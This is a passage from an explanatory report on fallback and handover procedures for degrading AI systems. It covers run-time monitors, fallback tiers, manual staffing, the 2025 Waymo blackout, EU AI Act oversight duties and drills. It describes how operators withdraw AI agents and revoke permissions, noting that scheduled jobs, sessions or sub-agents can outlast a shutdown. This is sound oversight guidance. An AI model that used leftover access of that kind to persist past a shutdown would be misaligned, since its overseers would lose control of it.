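*d* is the distance to the wall, *v* is the speed, *t* is the longest delay before the brakes respond, and *a* is the braking rate. The first term on the right is the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the monitor must switch when the wall is still 3 metres away. If the robot is carrying a stack of glass and can brake only half as hard, the monitor must switch at 5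 metres, so one without information about the load would switch too late.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states as a general requirement that detection and response must both finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable. It also recommends that the task model be unable to override local protection against collisions and excessive force. Otherwise, the same fault could disable both the controller and its safeguard.

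Brettin and colleagues apply a similar idea to the places where a car may drive. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site that it can't handle and calls a remote operator. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can't steer, and the car is outside the conditions its automation was designed for. Because the remote fallback can itself fail, they propose that a car should drive, with or without remote help, only where a dedicated onboard system can bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition. The proposal is conceptual, and they illustrate it with a single use case.

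This design suits a robot or a distillation column because engineers can measure its state, predict how the state will change and define which states are safe. But in open-ended language work, nobody can measure how close a letter about housing benefit is to harming the family that receives it. To decide whether the letter is safe to send, a monitor would have to work out whether the decision in it is right, which is the task the organisation gave to the AI system. There is also no simple, verified controller that could write the correct letter instead.

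An organisation can still get part of the benefit by restricting what the language model's output can do. It could hold every outgoing letter for an hour so that staff can recall it, or block any payment above £500 until a person approves it. Both rules have definite conditions that ordinary software can check. They limit the damage from a bad output but don't show whether an output is bad.

Like the physical safety limits described earlier, run-time assurance doesn't respond to a slow loss of quality that stays within safe limits. However, if the safeguard activates more and more often, that can be an early sign of such a loss.

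### Shelby's tiers

An organisation with dozens of AI systems can't prepare an elaborate fallback for each. Shelby sorts the systems into four tiers by how much an important service depends on each one and how easily the organisation could do without it. A system is *substitutable* if the organisation could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, *degradable* if it could work with less or no AI and stay within its impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if it has no viable fallback.

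| Tier | Importance to the service | Fallback | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to make the system replaceable |
| 2 | High | Another model, or a reduced or manual service | Rehearse the fallback and set a tolerance for working without the AI system |
| 3 | Low | None | Make sure the system doesn't spread into important services |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

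A system's tier can change even if the system itself does not. In one of Shelby's hypothetical examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a contact centre that could handle the calls, which puts the assistant in Tier 2. If the firm cuts the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1. In another example, a firm replaces its payment-monitoring rules with a learned model. If it has scrapped the rules, it has no fallback, and Shelby suggests that it might keep a maintained set of rules.

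Shelby's central claim is that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts as a control only if staff are available, can still do the work without the AI system and practise often enough. Otherwise the fallback is fictional, and the system should be classed as irreducible, regardless of what the register says.

The claim is a useful test for an auditor but a little too strict. A fallback with a third of the staff it needs is inadequate for the whole service, yet it may be enough for the most urgent third of cases. An organisation should therefore record both whether each fallback exists and how much work it can handle.

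### How many people a manual fallback needs

Suppose an AI system at a benefits office decides 900 claims a day, and a trained person needs 12 minutes for each. The work then takes

900 × 12 / 60 = 180 hours a day

At seven productive hours each, that takes about 26 people. If one in ten is on leave or ill on a given day, the office needs 29 on its list. People who haven't decided a claim for two years will be slower, and at 18 minutes a claim the office would need 39 of them to keep up.

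If only ten people are available, they can decide 350 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 550 a day. After 20 working days, 11,000 claims are waiting. If the AI system then returns and handles each day's new claims, the same ten people need more than 31 working days to clear the rest. The office should include this second period in its plans, because claimants will still be waiting.

Human approval would take much less staff time. At two minutes per proposal, reviewers would need 30 hours a day, or five people. But if a careful decision takes 12 minutes, a reviewer who spends two will mostly check whether the proposal looks reasonable. That may be enough to catch a claim filed under the wrong benefit, but probably not an income figure that the AI system misread on page nine.

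The service centre is in a better position. If a clerk needs two minutes to sort a letter, five clerks can sort all 1,000.

An office that can't find 26 people has to reduce the work instead. It could decide first-time claims by hand, extend existing payments for a month without a new decision and postpone routine reviews. Managers should agree on these priorities beforehand, because staff under pressure may otherwise choose the easiest claims.

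Warning time also helps. Edwards and Lee, in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, interviewed 12 retired air traffic controllers who had all worked in California. The controllers said the effect of a problem depended on whether they had expected it, whether it built up gradually and how long it lasted. Planning for expected bad weather, for example, could start 24 hours ahead. A gradual decline in an AI system could likewise give an office weeks to find staff, if someone was measuring the decline.

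### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also reports that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, creating a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

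The cars kept running and could mostly handle dark traffic lights. The weak point was the human fallback. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. A small team can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request it at once. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. If every car is on the road, that allows each one 84 seconds of help an hour.

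In a hypothetical case where the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute but 100 arrive each minute, 900 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request will take nearly 13 minutes to reach the front. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks. The outage therefore both created the need for remote help and threatened the connection to it.

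The evening's timeline comes from a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At 4 p.m. Waymo said it was still operating and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted the chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused its service at 6 p.m. but apparently did not tell the mayor immediately, and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive apologised for the "disconnect". Stopping the service took further work after the pause, because the cars had to pull over and return to their depots in waves.

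Sources disagree about how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number at over 1,500. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead cites nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's description is more plausible. Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so some must have stopped more than once.

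SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The emergency management department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and at least once emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline was another fallback with too few staff for a citywide event.

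In its account, Waymo links the pause to the length of the outage and the city's advice to stay off the streets. It mentions no limit on the number of waiting requests, or on waiting time, that would have required it to stop. Such a trigger would have suited this failure because the company's own system could measure the queue minute by minute.

Waymo responded by promising better emergency procedures and giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it removes some human checks. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often the assistants' answers changed what a car did, a figure Waymo's account doesn't include. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions would disclose how often their assistants intervene, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers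 for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

Others want a stronger fallback. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, and the engineer Philip Koopman wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, citing cars that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

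### Return to service

Waymo resumed service the day after the power cut and was still rolling out the update for its cars two days later. The return therefore depended on the blackout ending, even though the weakness in the fallback remained. That can be reasonable when the dangerous condition is rare and easy to recognise. Waymo set a similar condition in November 2026, when it suspended its Bay Area service during a storm until the roads improved (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026).

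A drifting model doesn't recover when the weather clears, so returning it to service takes more steps. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that an organisation find the technical and organisational causes of an incident, correct them, and validate the correction before the system returns to service. The system should resume only after someone has reauthorised it. The survey also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, because each failed attempt can add wear, delay or work for people. The sequence below adds a trial period and a stricter threshold, and no organisation has reported testing it.

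First, staff identify the cause of the sorter's errors. If the errors fall before anyone has found the cause, they may rise again for the same reason. Sometimes staff can't find the cause, especially in a rented model, and the organisation then has to rely on a longer trial.

Next, engineers test the fix on recent cases of the kind that failed, such as 200 letters about the heating allowance. They also rerun older cases, since retraining on the new letters may have made the sorter worse at handling letters about street lights. A better average score isn't enough, because the system may still have become much worse at one group of cases.

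The AI system then gives advice for a period but does not act. The sorter labels each letter while clerks do the sorting, preferably without seeing its labels, so that they don't copy them. Someone else examines the letters on which the sorter and the clerk disagree. With an error rate of 5 per cent for the sorter and 3 per cent for the clerks, that is about 80 letters a day. The centre shouldn't count every disagreement against the sorter, because the error will often be the clerk's.

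The more letters the trial includes, the more precisely it measures the sorter's error rate. If the sorter gets 5 per cent wrong in a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a good sorter from a mediocre one. With 1,000 letters it is about 1.4 points, and with a week's 5,000 it is about 0.6, assuming that errors are independent. Rare, serious errors take longer to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that the sorter loses fewer than one eviction letter in 1,000, the centre would need to check about 3,000 eviction letters and find that none were lost.

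The threshold for return should be stricter than the one for withdrawal, or the centre may switch back and forth. On the earlier cost figures, hand sorting costs £1,600 a day, including the clerks' mistakes, and the sorter's errors cost £200 a day for each percentage point of its error rate, so the two cost the same at 8 per cent. If the sorter returns at 7 per cent, it saves only £200 a day and must run for 20 days to cover the £4,000 cost of another withdrawal. At 5 per cent, it covers that cost in a week. The centre might therefore withdraw the sorter above 9 per cent and let it return only below 6 per cent.

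Finally, a named person renews the system's authority in writing, stating the version, the scope and the date of the next review. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists authorising restarts after failures among the ways people control robots. The renewal can be gradual, starting with street lights and adding benefits letters a fortnight later. The clerks also need to know that their part has ended. A clerk who doesn't trust the repaired sorter may keep coming in early to correct it, which would start the undeclared handover again.

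A long trial takes a lot of staff time when the fallback is labor-intensive. At the benefits office, each week of the trial takes 26 people away from other work. Managers there will want to cut the trial short, so they should agree on its length before the first failure.

### Half-finished tasks and open permissions

Withdrawing an AI agent is more complicated than withdrawing a sorter, because an agent may be partway through a task and hold permissions in several other systems. In the earlier example, an agent moves 240 misdirected letters and updates residents' records. If the centre stops it after 180 letters, somebody has to decide whether to finish the job, reverse it or leave it as it is. Without a reliable list of completed steps, a clerk may repeat some of them, which is harmless when the step is moving a letter but not when it is paying a resident.

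When shutting down an agent, staff should usually stop it from starting new tasks, let it finish the current small step, and then remove its permissions. If they remove permissions in the middle of a transfer, money may leave one account without reaching the other. If the agent is doing damage, they should cut its access at once and fix any incomplete steps afterwards.

An agent can leave more access behind than its operators remember. It may have passwords, open sessions, scheduled jobs, standing approvals to spend money, or other agents working for it. Switching off the model doesn't cancel any of these. A scheduled job could still send replies at midnight to letters the clerks have already answered by hand. The organisation needs a list of them before the failure, and the people who take over may need some of the same access.

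Conditions will have changed by the time the agent returns. Suppose clerks have moved 40 of the remaining 60 letters by hand and a resident has corrected her address. If the agent resumes from its old plan, it may look for letters that are no longer there and overwrite the new address with the old one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar point about robots, whose plans, permissions and estimates of their surroundings are valid only for a limited time. A returning agent should therefore discard its old plan, read the current records and receive new permissions only for the tasks that someone has approved for its return.

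## What do laws and standards require, and who is responsible after an undeclared handover?

The law may already dictate some of the triggers and fallbacks an organisation would otherwise design itself. For example, UN rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways set the number of seconds a driver has to take over. General rules on AI require that people can stop a system, and sometimes that they do stop it, but don't specify an error rate at which control must be handed over.

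### Powers to intervene in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess job applicants, creditworthiness or claims for public benefits. Most of these duties fall on either the *provider*, who develops the system, or the *deployer*, who uses it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the core requirements have not changed.

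The sorter at the service centre would probably be exempt from these duties, because one of the Act's recitals, or explanatory notes, gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task. The benefits office, whose AI system decides 900 claims a day, would still have to meet them. According to Legal 500, the Act also generally exempts systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. Drift does not change a model's design, so it would not bring an older system under the Act.

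The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, requires that the people supervising a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it in a safe state. Article 14 does not specify when anyone has to use these powers, so a system would still comply even if its supervisor watched it get worse for six months without stopping it.

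The EU AI Act makes backup arrangements optional for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their life and providers to declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. It lists redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", as one way to make a system robust. The idea of a formal trigger appears only in a recital, which helps people interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes one possible safeguard, a mechanism that safely interrupts a system operating outside "certain predetermined boundaries".

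In a guide that is not legally binding, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further and recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness declines, and shut itself down if they don't respond within a safe time. Providers still have to decide how large a decline triggers the alert and how long the system can safely wait. AESIA expects a draft European standard to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines a transfer of control but sets no error limit that would trigger one.

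### The duty to suspend

The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to a formal trigger. It requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.

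The deployer has to act on less evidence than a US nuclear operator, who may presume that a generator works until evidence shows otherwise. But the Act counts only risks that go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so someone still has to judge whether a risk is that serious.

Suppose the provider of the benefits system declares an accuracy of 95 per cent, and the office's monthly sample finds 88 per cent. The gap alone does not oblige the office to suspend the system. Extra errors that overpay people by a few pounds may endanger nobody, but if the system is refusing money to people who can't buy food without it, the office has good reason to see a risk. The obligation to suspend would come from the Act, but the office could make it easier to apply by deciding in advance that, for example, more than three wrongful refusals in a sample of 100 count as a reason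 to suspend.

This duty can conflict with the cost rule described earlier, under which an organisation with a poor fallback should tolerate more errors from its AI system. Article 26 contains no exception for a deployer whose staff would do worse than the system. It also doesn't require anyone to have a replacement ready, so an office that needs 26 people to decide claims by hand could obey the law and leave 900 claims a day undecided. It is also unclear whether restricting the system to simple claims would count as suspending its use.

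Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. An office would fail this test if its real oversight was a clerk who came in early to correct decisions without permission.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these logs may not reveal an undeclared handover. They record what the AI system decided. If the clerk makes her corrections in another program, the logs may contain no record of her involvement.

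### Reporting a drop in accuracy

Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents*. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A system also malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation.

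The draft therefore covers degradation as well as outages, but it does not define a significant drop. It does set a threshold for property damage, which should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price to count as serious.

A drop in accuracy must be reported only if it has caused, or probably caused, one of the listed harms. The draft covers interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale. When clerks correct a declining system's decisions, they prevent the harm that would require a report. The Commission wants the reports to serve as an early warning, but in an undeclared handover they would come only after the clerks had begun to miss serious errors.

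After a serious incident, a deployer should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The provider must report to the authorities immediately, and within 15 days at the latest. That limit drops to ten days if someone has died, and to two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

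The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, configuration changes and the disabling of monitoring tools. An engineer who quickly restores an earlier version could therefore destroy evidence. A fallback procedure should have staff save the degraded version, its settings and its logs first, and tell them whom to inform before they change anything.

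It is unclear when these reporting duties will start to apply in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, and Legal 500 does not list the article among the postponed sections. But those sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 may have little to apply to before December 2027.

Later guidance could still set a performance threshold. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among those the Commission planned for 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk.

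### NIST and the financial regulators

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations have ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and that people understand who is responsible for doing so. This covers more than the AI Act's duty to suspend, because a system can perform poorly without endangering anyone. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

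British financial regulators' rules on operational resilience require each firm to set its own impact tolerances and be able to stay within them during severe but plausible disruption. Each tolerance must include a length of time, which the firm chooses. A bank may add other measures, such as Shelby's tolerance for correctness, but the rules don't specifically require one.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to define alert thresholds and criteria that start their incident response, which amounts to a duty to write formal triggers. It is doubtful whether this duty covers a model that declines slowly, because DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. A credit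 model may drift without any security breach because the bank has gained a different kind of customer.

The AI Act partly relies on these financial rules. A bank fulfils Article 26's monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial law. The draft guidance would also limit many financial firms' reports under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights. If a bank reads DORA narrowly, a credit model that is only becoming less accurate could receive little attention under either law.

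### Takeover requests under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It prescribes the handover step by step:

1. When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, or detects a fault, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a *transition demand*.
2. If the driver does not respond, the car must make the request more urgent within four seconds.
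3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it does so, but it may start immediately after a severe failure.
4. A recorder stores the time of each change, including when the driver took over.

At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. It then needs another 160 metres or so to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit during the manoeuvre. Ten seconds is longer than the six in SWOV's experiment, where drivers still detected only 47 per cent of hazards.

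The regulation works only if the car detects the problem, so it offers little help with silent failures, such as a hazard that the sensors miss. It also depends on a fallback that needs no people. A car can usually stop, though stopping is not always safe, whereas an office can't let payments lapse because a manager hasn't responded within ten seconds.

Regulators could still copy the structure for other AI systems, with a defined condition, a deadline, a default if nobody responds and a time-stamped record. The UN forum responsible for the regulation has also worked on broader rules for automated driving, which depend more on the manufacturer's evidence that a car is safe, and on monitoring cars in use, than on fixed times.

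The texts also differ in what they provide for once the AI system stops working on its own.

| Text | What starts the response | Who must act | What does the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | A reason to think there may be an unacceptable risk | The deployer | Not specified |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Performance inconsistent with the intended use | People the organisation names | Not specified |
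| UK operational resilience rules | Disruption to an important service | The firm | Whatever keeps the service within the firm's tolerance |
| DORA | Thresholds the firm defines | The firm's incident staff | The firm's continuity and recovery plans |
| UN Regulation 157 | The car reaches its limits or detects a fault | The car, then the driver | The driver, or an automatic stop |

### Thresholds for dangerous capability

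Developers of the most advanced models publish safety policies with thresholds, but these apply when a model becomes too capable rather than when it degrades. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine also set conditions for halting deployment.

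METR's comparison of companies' policies for preventing AI catastrophes lists the dangers each policy covers, and declining reliability is not among them. Cohere's policy comes closest, covering insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. A model whose answers steadily got worse would move further from most of the policies' thresholds, so a customer should not expect them to start a fallback when the product declines. Companies revise these policies often, so some details of METR's comparison may be out of date.

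The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more useful here. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must say who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code is about *systemic risk*, large-scale harm from the most capable models, but a benefits office could still apply the same principle by giving anyone who takes on a responsibility the means to carry it out.

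### The moral crumple zone

None of these texts settles who is to blame if a tenant loses her home because her letter went missing. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident with a complex automated system often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in a *moral crumple zone* a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

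Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although automation and confusing instruments had shaped what the operators knew and could do. The argument rests on a few well-known cases, so it can't show how often blame is misplaced, and some operators do make serious mistakes.

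An undeclared handover can distort blame in two ways. Suppose the service centre's clerk moves an eviction letter to the wrong team during her early hour. The process chart shows the AI system in control, so the city may blame the supplier for the clerk's mistake. If investigators check the queue software instead, they will find her name recorded last for that letter. She may then take the blame for a failure that began with the sorter, continued because nobody was monitoring it, and reached her when she had 3.6 seconds for each letter.

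### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, engaged. According to Electrek, he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

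McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to CBT News, and attributed the rest to McGee. Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Punitive damages made up more than four fifths of the total of about $243 million, so the total is a poor guide to how the jury divided the fault.

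Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted by Carscoops. It also said his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name Autopilot misled people about a system that only assists the driver, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

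The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. They object to the size of the punitive damages and to what they see as a new duty on carmakers to adopt safety features not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the result may change.

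The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Tesla's defence would have put all the blame on the nearest human. The jury rejected it, which shows that a supervisor's fault need not excuse the company that designed the system. But McGee was able to steer and brake, and he took his eyes off the road. The jury may have judged him fairly in finding him mostly at fault, so the verdict can't show that juries wrongly blame supervisors.

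The case is also a limited guide to degraded AI systems, because the dispute was about how Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot, and nobody had to prove that it had got worse. A private driver's position differs from the clerk's too. Employers are often legally liable for mistakes their staff make at work, so the clerk is probably in more danger of losing her job than of paying damages.

### When a supervisor shares the fault

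Elish's idea can be taken too far. A person who accepts the job of supervising an AI system, understands its limits and has the power to stop it has made a commitment that others rely on. If she spends the afternoon watching films while the system refuses valid claims, she shares the blame, even though the system made every decision. Excusing every supervisor would also give supervisors less reason to do the job well, and people harmed by a system might find nobody willing to take responsibility.

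This argument is convincing when the supervisor had a fair chance to act. The driving research shows that people can accept a role without being able to perform it. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, more than a quarter of participants hit a stationary object, although they knew the system's limits and were looking at the road. An organisation that assigns someone a task that many attentive people fail should bear much of the blame for the result.

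A supervisor's responsibility therefore depends on whether they agreed to the role, knew about the problem, had the authority and skill to intervene, and had enough time. The case for holding McGee responsible is fairly strong on most of these points, since he was the driver and could have kept watching. The clerk never accepted responsibility for the whole queue, could not switch the sorter off and had far too little time. She was at fault for knowing about the problem and telling nobody, but that is much less serious than being responsible for every lost letter. The operations manager had the authority to act but didn't know about the problem. Her share of the responsibility depends on whether she should have known, for example because a monthly sample would have revealed the decline.

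### What a recorded declaration would change

A declaration would replace some guesswork with evidence about who or what was in control, though it would not decide who is to blame. In the example declaration for the service centre, Joan Pike took control of the queue at noon on 13 October. If a letter went missing at ten that morning, investigators would start with the sorter and the people responsible for monitoring it, whereas they would start with manual sorting if it went missing at two that afternoon. The recorder required by UN Regulation 157 similarly shows whether the car or the driver was in control at the moment of a crash.

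The record can also be used against the organisation, because it shows when managers knew. Once the benefits office has written down that its system is wrongly refusing claims, it can hardly argue that it had no reason to see a risk under Article 26. This creates an incentive to put less in writing, and a cautious lawyer might advise staff to do so. A regulator could reduce that incentive by treating a prompt declaration as a point in the organisation's favour. Writing less down is short-sighted in any case, since clerks can testify and emails survive, and an office that knew about the problem and kept no record will look worse than one that declared it and acted.

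Declarations can also create a new moral crumple zone. A manager could name Pike as the person in control, give her two clerks for work that needs five, and later use her signature as proof that the backlog was her fault. The form should also show how many letters she has to handle, how many staff she has, and who decided that number was enough.

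## How are fallback and handover procedures tested?

The number of clerks listed on a declaration form is an estimate until the organisation has tried the fallback. The organisation could test just the off switch, or it could let the AI system's output slowly get worse and see whether staff notice. Organisations publish very little about such tests on AI systems, so most figures come from airport security and experiments on how people use AI advice.

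### Four kinds of test

A *technical check* tests whether the switch works. At the service centre, an engineer would turn the sorter off and confirm that its labels no longer move letters and that clerks can open the manual queue. The check should also cover what happens during the switch. The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, which gives guidance on AI in healthcare, says designers should specify what the system does during a handover. It might carry on, hold its output steady or return to the last output known to be safe, and designers should limit how long this lasts. An engineer can do all of this in an afternoon, but it doesn't show whether the clerks can sort 1,000 letters.

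In a *discussion exercise*, often called a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented failure. This takes few resources and can reveal gaps in a plan, such as two managers who each expect the other to make the declaration. It can also show that a plan doesn't fit the work. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *When systems go dark*, leaders at Monument Health, a US hospital group, asked departments what they would do without their computer systems and concluded that a single plan led by the IT department would not work. But people in a discussion exercise can only estimate how long a task would take or how well they would do it. In 2024, more than 50 experts spent four hours on the US government's first discussion exercise about an AI security incident. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the event but gives no measure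 of how well they did.

Discussion exercises can include misleading AI output. TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* proposes one such 40-minute exercise for broadcast engineers. In its example, an AI-written summary confidently attributes the fault to a clock failure and recommends restarting network equipment, although the monitoring data don't support this. The trainee must work out what actually failed. However, trainees in an exercise already expect a problem.

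In an *AI-off drill*, staff do the work without the AI system for a set period. The organisation can measure their speed and accuracy, and check whether they still have the passwords, forms and reference lists they need.

In a *degradation trial*, testers gradually worsen the AI system's output without telling its users. Of the four tests, only this one can show whether staff would notice a decline and declare it, or quietly work around it. It is also the hardest to run safely. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes a related design, in which researchers plant AI errors and observe whether users spot them, whether a person steps in to help, and how quickly performance recovers.

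### What to measure

Three of the measures are intervals between four moments:

time to notice = *t*₁ − *t*₀

time to declare = *t*₂ − *t*₁

time to stable manual control = *t*₃ − *t*₂

The output starts to get worse at *t*₀. At *t*₁ somebody recognises a problem, either from the cases or from a chart, and at *t*₂ somebody makes a declaration. By *t*₃ people are keeping up with the work at an acceptable error rate. By week six of the opening example, somebody had recognised a problem but nobody had made a declaration.

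The organisation should also measure the error rate and the backlog while the fallback runs, and count *false declarations*, those made while the AI system is working normally. Without this count, a team that declared the sorter degraded too often would appear to be good at catching declines.

A drill that starts with an announcement can't measure how long staff take to notice a decline or declare it. If the manager says at nine o'clock that the sorter is off, then *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are all nine o'clock, and both intervals are zero no matter how attentive the staff are. A centre could pass such a drill every year and still let a real decline continue for six weeks.

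Performance after a decline can be summarised in one figure that reflects both how far it falls and how long it stays low. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, uses this formula:

share of performance kept = 1 − (1/*K*) × Σ max(0, 1 − *p*ₖ)

*p*ₖ is performance in period *k* divided by performance before the decline, and *K* is the number of periods. Liu applied it to an earlier experiment in which people chose chess moves with AI advice, and the quality of the advice fell from 80 to 20 per cent after 20 of the 30 trials. Participants made a good move 69.6 per cent of the time before the fall, 20.8 per cent in the next five trials and 32.8 per cent in the last five. The two ratios are 0.30 and 0.47, so participants kept an average of 38.5 per cent of their earlier performance. Among the 48 people whose results were suitable for individual analysis, only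 8.3 per cent regained at least 90 per cent of their own earlier level.

The moves participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice probably caused the loss. The experiment is only a partial guide to drift, because the quality of the advice fell all at once and participants had just ten trials to adapt.

Liu also found, in a study of art judgements, that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A trial should therefore include plenty of correct outputs and penalise staff for rejecting them. In Liu's study of logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately, but they did no better when the AI misled them. This makes a survey of how confident staff feel a poor substitute for a trial.

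### False threats in airport baggage

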